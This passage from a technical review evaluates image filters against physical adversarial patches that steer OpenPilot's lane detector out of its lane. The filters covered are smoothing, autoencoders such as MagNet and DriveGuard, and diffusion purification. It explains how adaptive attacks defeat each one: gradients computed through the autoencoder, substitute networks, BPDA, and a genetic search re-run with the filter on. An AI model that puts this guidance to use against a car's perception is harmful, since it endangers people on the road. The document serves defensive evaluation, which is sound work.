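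Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on images with the same amount of noise. A lane detector trained this way could learn to rely less on fine detail and more on averages over larger areas, which might change its response to a patch. But this means retraining the detector, which a filter is supposed to avoid. *Securing the Lane* (2025) found that noise reduced attack success in a driving simulator. Interpreting this or any other favorable result for noise requires knowing whether the detectors were also trained on noisy frames.

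Another option is to leave the main network unchanged and train a second one, called a denoiser, to remove the added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to the image, runs the denoiser, and passes the result to an existing classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a later version in which the denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in steps. The method picks the step whose noise level matches σ. In both versions, the denoiser is meant to remove the added noise, not the attack. A dirty road patch looks like part of an ordinary road, so an accurate denoiser should restore the stains along with everything else.

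### Why certified guarantees do not cover a road patch

Noise can provide a mathematical guarantee through a method called randomized smoothing. The system runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer on a random noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

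R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and R is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 1.16.

The proof starts from the fact that changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If this shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of noisy copies largely overlap, so the probabilities can change only a little. For two classes and a change of size r, p_A falls at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The answer stays the same as long as this value is above one half.

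A radius of 1 is small. Cohen and colleagues note that it allows a change of 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, their best classifier for that radius gave a correct and certified answer for 37% of images. At radius 3, their best classifier did so for 12%.

A road patch is a much larger change. Given the camera geometry above, a patch that starts 7 m ahead covers roughly 48,000 pixels of the frame. Sato and colleagues report an L2 change of 0.066 at the default setting. If we read this as the root-mean-square change per pixel, the total L2 change is 0.066 × √48,000, or about 14.

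The noise in the lane-detection tests was too weak to certify a change of that size. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is about 4σ, even if every copy produces the same answer. The strongest noise that Sato and colleagues tried has σ = 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, which limits the radius to about 0.2. A change that large, spread evenly over 48,000 pixels, would alter each pixel by less than a quarter of a gray level. A radius of 14 would need σ = 3.5, a standard deviation of almost 900 levels in an image with only 256. Even averaged over 100 pixels, such noise would be nearly as strong as the contrast of fresh paint.

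A higher-resolution camera would not help. Larger images tolerate more noise because more pixels show each object, as Cohen and colleagues point out, but the patch also covers more pixels. Doubling the resolution in both directions doubles both the noise that the lane lines can withstand and the total size of the patch's change.

In this form, randomized smoothing is also too slow for a car. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting from 100 noisy copies without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds, the length of three camera frames. The filter that Sato and colleagues tested runs the detector on only one noisy copy of each frame, so it involves no vote and provides no guarantee.

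Another obstacle is that the theorem concerns classes, while a lane detector outputs positions. This is less serious, because Cohen and colleagues cite a more general result that covers the average of any output between 0 and 1, and a lane position could be rescaled to that range. OpenPilot's detector also has a memory, which the attack has already altered by the second attacked frame. A guarantee for the image alone does not cover changes to that memory.

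An attack may fail even where there is no certificate. For changes larger than R, Cohen and colleagues prove only that some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would change its answer, and a real network may behave better than that worst case.

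## Rebuilding the frame with an autoencoder

JPEG compression, blur and noise each apply a fixed rule, while an autoencoder is a neural network that learns from ordinary images which details to keep. Used as a filter, it compresses each frame into a limited set of numbers and rebuilds the frame from them. This is meant to remove any attack pattern, since ordinary images don't contain one.

### How an autoencoder learns

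An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder e turns an image x into a set of numbers, the code, and the decoder d turns the code back into an image, so the filter is g(x) = d(e(x)). Training takes N clean images and adjusts both parts to minimize the average squared difference between each image and its rebuilt version:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ))‖²

No one has to label the images or supply examples of attacks, because each image is its own correct answer.

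If the code has room for every pixel, the network can learn to copy any image, including an attacked one. A smaller code forces it to favor patterns that are common in the training images. Encoders often shrink the image by pooling, for example by replacing each 2 by 2 square of values with its average. After three such steps, each position in the code covers 8 by 8 pixels, the same area as a JPEG block.

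### The hope behind MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) proposed using autoencoders to defend image classifiers. Most possible combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers picture the tiny fraction that are natural images as a thin surface, called a manifold. Meng and Chen expected an attacked image to lie slightly off this surface, where the classifier was not trained. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should output images close to the surface, so it should turn an attacked image into a similar normal one. They called this autoencoder the reformer.

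MagNet also has detectors, which reject an image if the autoencoder rebuilds it poorly. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the detectors as handling large changes and the reformer as handling small ones. Sato and colleagues tested only the reformer on lane detection, although the stains on a dirty road patch are fairly large changes. A detector would create a problem for a moving car, which still has to steer after rejecting a frame.

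### Four networks for driving frames

The lane-detection tests used four autoencoders. From strongest to weakest compression, they are Arch-2, Arch-1, mnist and cifar10. The last two use Meng and Chen's designs for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Sato and colleagues added Arch-1 and Arch-2, which have more pooling layers, because OpenPilot's frames are much larger.

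All four networks were trained on comma2k19, the collection of recorded drives that also supplied the test clips. The training data excluded the 80 test scenarios, which the networks might otherwise have rebuilt unusually well. The training and test frames still come from the same collection, so the networks might do worse on a car with a different camera.

The cifar10 design barely compresses the frame. It has no pooling, and its middle layers hold three values per pixel. For a 512 by 256 color frame, that makes 393,216 values, as many as in the frame. The mnist design pools once, which leaves a quarter as many.

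In both designs, each output pixel also depends only on a small window of input pixels around it. In the cifar10 network, three layers each combine 3 by 3 pixels, so the window is 7 by 7 pixels. In the mnist network, it is at most 16 by 16 pixels. The stain from the median-filter example covers about 40 by 18 pixels, so near its middle the window contains only stain. A uniform gray window looks the same whether it shows a stain or a lighter road, so a network that has learned to copy gray road should copy the stain too.

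### What strong compression loses first

More pooling widens the window and leaves less room for detail, but the loss function does little to favor using that room for lane lines. Suppose a distant piece of line is 2 pixels wide, 20 pixels long, and 100 levels brighter than the asphalt. Leaving it out adds 40 × 100² = 400,000 to the squared error. Getting the shade of the road wrong by only 3 levels over the roughly 48,000 pixels that a patch covers adds slightly more, 432,000. Correcting that small error in the asphalt therefore reduces the loss about as much as drawing the line.

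Large stains matter far more by this measure. At the default setting, the patch changes the road by a root-mean-square of about 17 levels, so a rebuilt frame without the stains would differ from the camera's frame by about 13.6 million. The patch is not in the training data, but a network that dropped real stains of similar size would have had a high loss. Training therefore favors networks that keep broad stains and lose distant lines. Giving lane-line pixels extra weight in the loss should preserve the lines better but would not remove the stains.

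In the tests, none of the four networks stopped the attack without also harming normal driving.

### Why dirt may count as normal road

MagNet depends on attacked images looking different from the training images, but the dirty road patch imitates ordinary stains and repairs. Recorded drives on public roads presumably contain plenty of real stains and repairs, so an autoencoder trained on those recordings should learn to rebuild such marks.

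Meng and Chen define a normal image as one that occurs naturally with more than a negligible probability. The patch is not normal by that definition, because no natural process arranges stains to bend a detected lane. But the arrangement extends over as much as 36 m of road, so a network with a 16-pixel window cannot respond to it, and each small piece of the patch may look like ordinary dirt.

Arch-1 and Arch-2 have wider windows, so they might capture more of the arrangement. But they were trained on the same roads, and nothing in that training taught them to distinguish harmful stains from harmless ones.

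### DriveGuard and the previous frame

Using more than one frame can improve an autoencoder for driving. *DriveGuard* (Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and Theocharides, 2021) uses the current frame and the one before it. Two encoders process the frames separately for two layers and then merge. Skip connections carry fine detail from the current frame to the decoder, bypassing the most compressed part of the network.

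The loss combines the mean squared error (MSE) with SSIM, an index that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images:

L = MSE + 0.1 × (1 − SSIM)

Unlike MagNet's reformer, DriveGuard trains on damaged frames and learns to reproduce the clean originals. Three of every four training frames could contain damage. The types of damage were random noise, blank regions and lines in random places. At the strongest test level, a frame had up to 49 blank regions and lines.

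Kyrkou and colleagues measured the effect on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The table gives averages over all noise levels on simulated drives. Intersection over union is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area. A bilateral filter is a blur that mostly averages pixels of similar brightness.

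| Filter | Correctly labeled pixels | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| DriveGuard, two frames | 67.9% | 0.302 |
| Same loss and skip connections, one frame | 61.5% | 0.263 |
| Plain autoencoder, one frame | 52.9% | 0.202 |
| Median filter | 52.8% | 0.248 |
| Bilateral filter | 54.5% | 0.199 |

On undamaged frames, the segmentation network matched its unfiltered score of 74.9% with DriveGuard but reached only about 60% with the plain autoencoder. A simple autoencoder can therefore considerably degrade ordinary driving frames, which could also hurt lane detection. Over all noise levels, the plain autoencoder did no better than a median filter.

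Kyrkou and colleagues did not test optimized patches. They distinguish their distortions from adversarial examples because random damage lowers image quality but is not designed to produce a particular output. They also did not test lane detection, although in one example the network restored a missing road line and an arrow.

The previous frame helps the network repair randomly placed damage because the damage usually covers a different part of the road in the next frame. But a road patch stays in the same place on the road, and at 45 mph (72 km/h) the car moves only about 1 m between OpenPilot's frames. The previous frame therefore shows the same stains from 1 m farther back, with no clean view of the asphalt underneath. The skip connections would probably also help preserve the stains in the rebuilt frame.

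### An attacker can work straight through the network

An autoencoder consists of weighted sums, averages and smooth functions, so it has ordinary gradients. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder computes the gradient backward through the lane detector, the decoder and the encoder to the original frame. Standard machine-learning software does this automatically. Unlike a rounding filter, an autoencoder doesn't require the attacker to use a smooth stand-in, as in BPDA.

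Meng and Chen themselves recognized that an attacker who knows the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one larger network. When they tried such an attack, every attacked image still fooled the classifier after passing through the autoencoder.

Later autoencoders did no better. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a probability distribution, in front of a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. The classifier correctly labeled 99.4% of the rebuilt clean images. An adaptive attack that changed each pixel by up to 16/255 reduced its accuracy to zero.

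Rebuilding can even strengthen an attack. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined APE-GAN, a similar defense that trains the rebuilding network against a second network. Their attack, computed through the rebuilding network, succeeded every time. Rebuilding the attacked images increased their average L2 distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8 and strengthened the faint lines that the attack had added.

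### Breaking MagNet without the exact network

To defend against the informed attacker, Meng and Chen trained several autoencoders and picked one at random for use. A term in the loss rewarded differences between the autoencoders. The attacker would know the design and the training data but not the exact weights. In this setting, the classifier correctly classified 80% of attacked images.

Carlini and Wagner got around this by training 32 autoencoders of their own. They then searched for an image x′, close to the original x, that fooled the classifier behind all their reformers and also passed all their detectors:

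minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + k Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ is the j-th reformer, and ℓ measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong answer the attacker wants. Dⱼ is a detector's score, and τⱼ is the threshold above which it rejects an image. The weights c and k balance the three terms. To leave a margin for error, Carlini and Wagner set their detectors to reject 1% of normal images, while the defender's rejected only 0.1%. (At twenty frames a second, even 0.1% means one false alarm every 50 seconds.)

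They then tested these images on 16 autoencoders that the attack had never used. The attack succeeded for 99% of images on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. MagNet did force the attacker to make larger changes, by 37% on MNIST (from 1.64 to 2.25) and 50% on CIFAR-10 (from 0.30 to 0.45).

An attacker with a road patch could probably make such an increase and still succeed. Sato and colleagues tested a stronger pattern with an L2 change of 0.109, 65% more than the default 0.066. In their survey, fewer than 20% of drivers said they would take over driving 2.5 seconds before an attack with this pattern succeeded. The comparison between digits and roads is loose, but it suggests that a defense has to do more than make the attacker use somewhat brighter stains.

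Keeping a car's autoencoder secret would therefore give limited protection. An attacker needs only driving footage to train substitutes, and the comma2k19 driving dataset is public. Patches can even transfer between different lane detectors. When Sato and colleagues optimized a patch for one of three OpenPilot versions, it succeeded on the other two in 63% of cases on average. Anyone testing an autoencoder as a filter should attack it with patches optimized on that exact network. To check a claim that secrecy protects the filter, they should also try patches optimized on separately trained copies.

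### Rebuilding with a diffusion model

Newer defenses replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues called their version DiffPure. It first adds noise to the image:

x(t) = √α × x + √(1 − α) × ε

Here ε is random noise, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the time t increases. The diffusion model then works backward from x(t) to a clean-looking image. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move apart as the noise increases, so enough noise should hide the attack, but too much also hides the image's content.

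For CIFAR-10 they used t = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 gray levels, three times the strongest noise in the lane-detection tests. That is enough to hide a change of 8 levels in a single pixel. But averaged over the 720 pixels of a 40-by-18 stain, the noise is only 1.5 levels, so a broad stain can survive this step too.

DiffPure's measured robustness fell as attacks improved. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used a method that solves an equation backward instead of storing every step. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, showed that this method depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver and can produce poor gradients. They approximated the process with fewer denoising steps and computed the gradient through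 those directly. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and saved memory by recomputing intermediate results. The table shows classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DiffPure as the defense, against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| Fixed attack, Nie and colleagues | 89.6% |
| Adaptive attack, Nie and colleagues | 70.6% |
| Adaptive attack, Lee and Kim | 46.8% |
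| Adaptive attack, *ADBM* | 45.8% |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that DiffPure removes the attack completely. Another diffusion defense, GDMP, dropped from 75.6% to 24.1% when Lee and Kim replaced approximate gradients with better ones.

Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers as well, and concluded that these defenses evade attacks mainly through randomness rather than by removing the pattern. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification rarely restores the original input and more often smooths or redirects the change.

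The most worrying result for roads involves DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image. These changes resemble natural image content, so a denoiser tends to keep them. *TARO* (2026) tested the attack on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure and against single-step denoising, and accuracy fell to 0.0% for both. TARO's own purifier held up substantially better, but a dirty road patch has the same advantage as DiffBreak because its stains are broad and look natural.

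Such attacks take effort. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attempt that used a substitute network for the gradients did almost no damage, leaving accuracy at 69%. A successful attack on 64 correctly classified images lowered accuracy to about 28% on average and took two days on two A100 data-center processors. A road patch would take more computation, because the attacker needs gradients through the purifier for many frames. But the attacker can do all this work in advance, and the resources required are falling. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients with less memory.

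None of these studies tested a lane detector, and almost all used image classifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) is an exception. It tested defenses for AI agents that operate web pages from full-size screenshots, and some of the attacks made visible changes. Its results for two simple filters follow the same pattern. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defense was JPEG compression at quality 60, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise.

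### Twenty frames a second

The small autoencoders are fast enough for a car. By a rough count, the mnist design needs 37 million multiplications per frame and the cifar10 design needs 32 million. At a billion multiplications per second, either would take most of the 50 milliseconds between frames, but the graphics chips that usually run neural networks are far faster.

DiffPure is much too slow for real-time lane detection. On an Nvidia V100, a data-center processor, it took between 5 and 17 seconds per image, depending on the amount of noise. At t = 0.1, one ImageNet photograph took 11 seconds, and OpenPilot's camera would have delivered more than 220 frames in that time. Nie and colleagues call the method unsuitable for real-time tasks.

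Using fewer denoising steps would reduce the running time. ADBM tested a single-step version that kept 91.8% accuracy on clean images and 41.4% under adaptive attack, close to the results with a hundred steps. Dividing DiffPure's running time by its number of steps gives about 0.1 seconds per step on the V100, or two camera frames. A newer processor or a smaller network might bring that below 50 milliseconds. However, single-step denoising is one of the two methods that DiffBreak reduced to 0.0%.

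## Measured effects on attacks and on normal driving

A tester has to measure both the attack success rate and the benign success rate at every filter setting, because a useless filter can score well on one of them. A filter that turns every frame black would defeat any road patch, and a filter that changes nothing never harms normal driving.

### Two rates at every setting

The results are easiest to read on a plot with one point per setting, with benign success on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical. OpenPilot without a filter is in the top right corner because the car keeps its lane on a clean road and the default dirty road patch succeeded in all 80 scenarios. A good filter would move the point straight down, while one that merely degrades the image also moves it left because normal driving gets worse.

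A trivial defense gives a baseline for judging the points in between. Suppose the car switches lane centering off at random in 10% of drives, and we count each of those drives as a benign failure. The benign success rate and the attack success rate both fall to 90%. A filter with 90% benign success is therefore interesting only if its attack success rate is well below 90%.

The scoring rules affect what these rates mean. *Hold Tight and Never Let Go* (Sato, Jia and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the dirty road patch study, measures the sideways distance between the car's paths with and without the attack. If both paths include the filter, and the filter alone makes the car drift out of its lane, the drift cancels out and the attack counts as stopped even though the car has left the lane. Reporting a third rate, the share of attacked runs in which the car stays in its lane, would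 avoid this problem.

Success rates also depend on the time limit. If a filter delays the lane departure from 0.9 to 2.6 seconds, the attack counts as a failure because an average driver could react in time, but the car still leaves the lane if the driver doesn't react. Studies should therefore report success times alongside success rates.

The benign success rate is also a coarse measure. On a local road, a car can drift up to 28 cm to either side and the run still counts as a success. In simulator runs without a patch or a filter, Sato and colleagues found an average maximum deviation of at most 1.8 cm. A filter could increase that deviation fifteenfold without causing a single benign failure, so the largest deviation in each run is also worth reporting.

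The car's position has to come from the simulator or the motion model, because an attacked lane detector can report that the car is centered when it is leaving its lane. In the Camry test, the lane departure warning never triggered in the ten attacked runs, because it relied on the same detector.

Some studies report a different quantity, the share of successful attacks that a filter neutralizes. Call this share N, and let A be the attack success rate without the filter. Let M be the share of previously failed attacks that succeed once the filter is on. The attack success rate with the filter is then

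A′ = A(1 − N) + (1 − A)M

If an attack succeeds in 60% of scenarios, and a filter neutralizes half of those successes (N = 50%) but turns a quarter of the failures into successes (M = 25%), attack success falls to 40%. Counting only the neutralized attacks would give 30%. M can be above zero because rounding filters sometimes make a stain stronger. N equals the relative drop in attack success only if M is zero or the attack always succeeded without the filter. N also doesn't measure the effect on normal driving, so a filter that turned every frame black would score 100%.

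### What 80 scenarios can establish

A test with no failures in 80 scenarios rules out only failure rates above about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. A filter with a true failure rate of p passes all 80 with probability (1 − p)⁸⁰, which is about 5% when p = 3.7%.

The 80 scenarios overstate the evidence on normal driving because they come from only 40 clips. Without a patch, the left and right versions of a clip are the same drive, so every filter except random noise will give the same result twice. With no failures in 40 drives, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.2%.

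The clips are also short, at ten seconds each, and add up to only 400 seconds of driving. Even if the car never left its lane in that time, the true rate could be as high as 27 departures per hour. The drives were easy, too, because Sato and colleagues chose free-flowing traffic to make room for the patches. If a filter got through the whole comma2k19 collection, over 33 hours of driving, without a departure, the same confidence level would put the rate below about one departure per 11 hours, and that limit is still far too high for a product.

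When a study tries many settings on the same clips, one is more likely to do well by luck. A setting that fails on 5% of drives has a 13% chance of passing all 40 clips. If a tester tries twenty settings and keeps the best, its measured benign success rate will tend to be higher than its true rate. Testing only the chosen setting on a second set of clips would correct this.

### Five filters on OpenPilot

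Sato and colleagues tested each filter at varying strengths, using the same 80 scenarios and success criteria as for the undefended system.

| Filter | Settings, from mildest to strongest |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 bits |
| Gaussian noise | σ from 0.001 to 0.1 (about 0.13 to 13 gray levels) |
| Median blur | Windows 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels wide |
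| Autoencoder | cifar10, mnist, Arch-1, Arch-2 |

For all five filters, attack success was still 99% to 100% at every setting where benign success stayed at 100%. Since 99% means 79 of the 80 attacks succeeded, no setting that left normal driving intact stopped more than one attack.

Each filter lowered the attack success rate at some settings, but it also lowered the benign success rate. In a conference talk, Sato and colleagues gave the example of bit-depth reduction, which stopped 46% of the attacks but failed in 10% of normal driving. They were probably describing a reduction to 2 or 3 bits, since milder rounding hardly changes the contrast of the stains or the lane lines.

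On the plot, this setting lies at 90% benign success and 54% attack success. That is clearly better than switching lane centering off at random, so the filter affects the attack more than it affects normal driving. With 80 attacks, the measured 46% attack failure rate is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 57%. With 40 different drives, the measured 10% failure rate in normal driving is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 23%.

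A filter that makes the car leave its lane in 10% of runs without an attack would still be useless. If each run covers a whole ten-second clip, that is about one lane departure every 100 seconds on ordinary roads.

We can also ask how common patches would have to be for such a filter to prevent more departures than it causes. Divide the road into ten-second stretches, and let q be the share of them with a patch. Let a be the share of attacks the filter stops, and b the share of normal stretches on which it fails. If every unfiltered attack succeeds, the filter reduces the total number of departures only when

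q > b/(a + b)

With a = 0.46 and b = 0.10, q, the share of ten-second stretches with a patch, must exceed 18%. At 65 mph (105 km/h), each stretch is about 290 m long, so this would require a patch about every mile (1.6 km). Real attacks would be much rarer, so b has to be extremely close to zero, and a test on 40 clips can't show that it is.

A car could instead switch the filter on only when an alarm signals a possible attack. The same formula then applies to the stretches with an alarm, and at least 18% of the alarms would have to be genuine. If one stretch in a million had a patch and the alarm caught every one, false alarms would have to occur on fewer than five stretches in a million. Xu and colleagues' detection system gave false alarms on around 5% of normal images.

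### Why weakening the attack is not enough

The steering limit may explain why mild filters hardly changed the attack success rate. In the miniature test, the patch made OpenPilot command 24.5° of steering, but OpenPilot can change the steering angle by only 25° per second. At 45 mph (72 km/h), Sato and colleagues' figure of 0.3 mm of sideways movement in a single frame implies that each degree of steering accelerates the car sideways by about 0.19 m/s². The table uses these numbers to estimate how soon the car leaves its lane on a local road if a filter reduces the commanded angle.

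| Steering angle requested under attack | Time to leave the lane |
|---|---|
| 24° | 0.71 s |
| 12° | 0.72 s |
| 6° | 0.82 s |
| 3° | 1.05 s |
| 1.5° | 1.44 s |

Halving the requested steering angle delays the lane departure by about a hundredth of a second, because the car leaves its lane before the steering reaches 24°. Even at 1.5°, the car leaves the lane well within the 2.5-second limit.

The estimate assumes that the patch stays in view, but at this speed a 24 m patch is visible for about 1.2 seconds and a 36 m patch for about 1.8 seconds. It also assumes a constant steering request, while a partly corrected detector would begin to steer the car back as it drifted. The smallest angles are therefore less dangerous than the table suggests. Still, a filter clearly has to remove most of the bend in the detected lane before the score changes.

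The 46% probably means that the filter removed nearly all of the bend in about half of the scenarios. If it had halved the bend in every scenario, almost all the attacks would still have succeeded.

A very strong attack can hide differences between filters because it may still succeed after a filter weakens it. Without any filter, attacks with an 18 m patch area succeeded in 82.5% of scenarios, compared with 100% for 36 m. Shorter patches would reveal small improvements that longer ones hide, which would help rank filters. The strongest patch is still the right test of whether a filter protects a car.

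### Did the patches account for the filters?

How to interpret the 46% also depends on whether Sato and colleagues re-optimized the patches with each filter on, which they don't specify in their description of the test.

The released code does not show whether the patches were generated with the filters running. The study's public repository, ASGuard-UCI's *DRP-attack*, has a separate branch for each of the five filters. Its main program generates patches, so the filter branches may generate new ones with the filter running, but they may equally well load finished patches and test them. The repository's instructions only list the branches. *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2022), a thesis by one of the study's two lead authors, discusses defenses against the patch but leaves out the filter experiment.

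If the patches were not re-optimized against the rounding, the 46% probably overestimates the protection. The optimizer stops once a patch moves the simulated car far enough, so it does not make the patch robust to further disturbance. An attacker who knew about the rounding could adjust the stains and might recover much of the attack's lost effectiveness.

If the researchers optimized the patches again, the 46% is more informative but could still be too high, because a simple optimizer may miss patches that work against a rounding filter.

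The main negative result holds whichever kind of patch the test used. An attacker who knows the filter could use the best patch from this test, and would then succeed in at least 99% of these scenarios at the settings that kept benign success at 100%. Uncertainty about the patches matters only for the settings that seemed to offer some protection.

### False lane lines made of sunlight

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* provides an independent check on four of the five filters, using false lane lines made of sunlight. The researchers chose the width, length, position and angle of these bright stripes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them. Half of each candidate's score depended on how much of the stripe the detectors marked as a lane line, and half on how many of the three detectors it fooled.

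The researchers tested the defenses only on frames in which the stripes had already fooled a given detector. They filtered each frame, ran the detector again and checked whether the false line was gone. They also tried a Kalman filter, which tracks the detected lines over several frames instead of altering the image. It predicts where each line should appear next and combines that prediction with the new detection.

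| Defense | Share of successful attacks neutralized |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 1 | 39–45% |
| JPEG, quality 30 or higher | Usually below 25% |
| Bit-depth reduction, 4–5 bits | 10–12% on TwinLiteNet and HybridNets, up to about 18% on CLRerNet |
| Bit-depth reduction, other depths | Less than at 4–5 bits |
| Gaussian noise, all strengths | Close to zero |
| Median blur, all window sizes | Close to zero |
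| Kalman tracking | 58.5–68.0% |

These figures are values of N, so we can't compare them directly with attack success rates on OpenPilot. The test left out every frame in which the stripes had failed, so it could not reveal cases where a filter made a false line more convincing. Each detector also had its own set of frames, which makes small differences between detectors hard to interpret.

The study did not measure normal driving, so its warning about quality 1 is a prediction. A simple test would have been to run each filter on the same road without the stripes and count how many real lane lines disappeared. Without that count, we can't rule out that some of the 39–45% comes from the detector no longer finding lines of any kind.

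The result for bit-depth reduction is odd. The stripes were 25 units brighter than the road on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, or roughly 60 gray levels on dark asphalt. Rounding to 4 bits shifts a gray level by at most 8 or 9, so the stripes must have remained plainly visible. Perhaps some detections were already borderline, and the bands created by rounding changed the result. The coarser depths did even worse, although 2-bit rounding can merge a stripe with the road. It can also increase the contrast between them, and may have done so more often on these frames.

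Neutralizing a frame is also different from preventing a departure. In simulations with OpenPilot 0.9.5, a single false line never caused a safety violation, because the car soon returned to following the real lane or the curb. The attack needed two parallel stripes that together looked like a lane. If JPEG at quality 1 removed each stripe independently in 45% of frames, both would remain in only 30%. But the stripes have similar brightness, so the filter probably tends to remove both or neither.

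Attacks with 35 m stripes succeeded in an average of 93% of the simulated runs, and attacks with shorter stripes succeeded less often. A filter that erased only the far end of each stripe might prevent some departures, even if the detector still marked a false line in every frame. The study did not test the filters in these simulations, so the filters' effect on the car's path remains unknown.

The stripes were a fixed attack, since the researchers did not repeat the search with the filters on. An attacker could easily do so by filtering every trial image before scoring it, because a genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate and no gradients. The percentages in the table are therefore probably optimistic.

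Kalman tracking gave the best result, perhaps because a false line that appears suddenly conflicts with the line's position in earlier frames. It is less clear whether tracking would stop a dirty road patch, which distorts the reported position of real lines. OpenPilot 0.7.0 already carried information from one frame to the next, and the patch still succeeded every time. Strong tracking also has a drawback, because a car must respond when its real lane splits, narrows or shifts at roadworks.

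### A simulator study in favor of noise

The noise results in *Securing the Lane*, a 2025 study from Graz University of Technology, conflict with those of both these tests. The study tested defenses against patch attacks on four neural networks (RESA, SCNN, ResNet50 and ERFNet) in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Gaussian noise and adversarial training both significantly reduced attack success without lowering accuracy, but Gaussian blur performed worse than expected.

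One possible explanation is that the patches relied on fine detail that noise could disrupt. Dirty road patches are broad and already designed to withstand blur, so they would resist noise too. But blur removes fine detail more directly than noise does, so it should also have helped if the patches depended on that detail, unless the blur was very weak.

A more likely explanation is that the Graz detectors were also trained on noisy images, which would explain why noise did not reduce their accuracy. Noise would then be more than a filter, since it would work somewhat like adversarial training, the study's other successful defense. An engineer can check this by testing detectors trained with and without noise, each on camera frames with and without noise.

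Noise strength could also matter, since a simulator study might add more noise than the OpenPilot test did. Rendered roads tend to have cleaner surfaces and sharper lane lines than filmed ones, so their lines may stay visible under noise that would hide worn paint on a real road.

"Accuracy" usually refers to separate images, so it can mean something different from benign success. A small loss of accuracy can be harmless if the errors are scattered, but dangerous if they all fall on one difficult bend. A noise filter that preserves accuracy in a simulator would still need to be tested on real recordings of normal driving.

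None of this shows that the Graz result is wrong. That result is a reason to test noise again, with a detector trained for it and an attacker who knows about it. It does not support adding noise to the input of an already trained detector, because Sato and colleagues tried that on OpenPilot and it failed.

### Filters on other driving models

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested image processing on two other targets: OpenPilot's prediction of the vehicle ahead, and YOLO, a widely used object detector. It compared image processing with adversarial training, contrastive learning (which trains a network to represent similar images similarly) and diffusion models. It found that these methods had both strengths and limitations against complex attacks.

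Even a clear success at following another car would not carry over to lane detection, because a vehicle is much larger than a lane line. With the camera figures used earlier, a car 1.8 m wide appears about 82 pixels wide at a distance of 20 m, and a 10 cm lane line less than 5 pixels wide. A median filter with a 10-pixel window would leave the car's outline almost unchanged but erase the line. The benign success rate for following another car could therefore stay at 100% at a filter setting where lane centering no longer works.

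OpenPilot uses the same camera image to steer and to estimate distance, so a filter placed directly behind the camera would affect both. An engineer who chooses a strong setting to protect the distance estimate might make the steering worse. Separate filters would avoid this if the two tasks used separate networks. If they share a network, the test on normal driving has to cover everything that network predicts.

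## Attacking through filters that block gradients

Re-optimizing a patch with the filter switched on is hard if the filter rounds values, because ordinary attacks follow the gradient and rounding sets it to zero. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) solves this by replacing the filter with a smooth approximation, but only while computing gradients.

### Why the gradient disappears

A 4-bit filter outputs only multiples of 17, so every input level from 94 to 110 comes out as 102. If an attacker brightens a pixel from 100 to 101, the filtered frame stays the same, and so does the detector's output. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero. The filter's output changes only at jumps, such as the one between 110 and 111, where the gradient does not exist.

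The chain rule shows the same thing. With the filter g, the detector f and the attacker's objective J, and with z = g(x) for the filtered frame,

∇ₓ J(f(g(x))) = g′(x)ᵀ ∇_z J(f(z))

The last factor, which describes how the filtered frame should change, may be large. But the filter's slope, g′(x), is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too.

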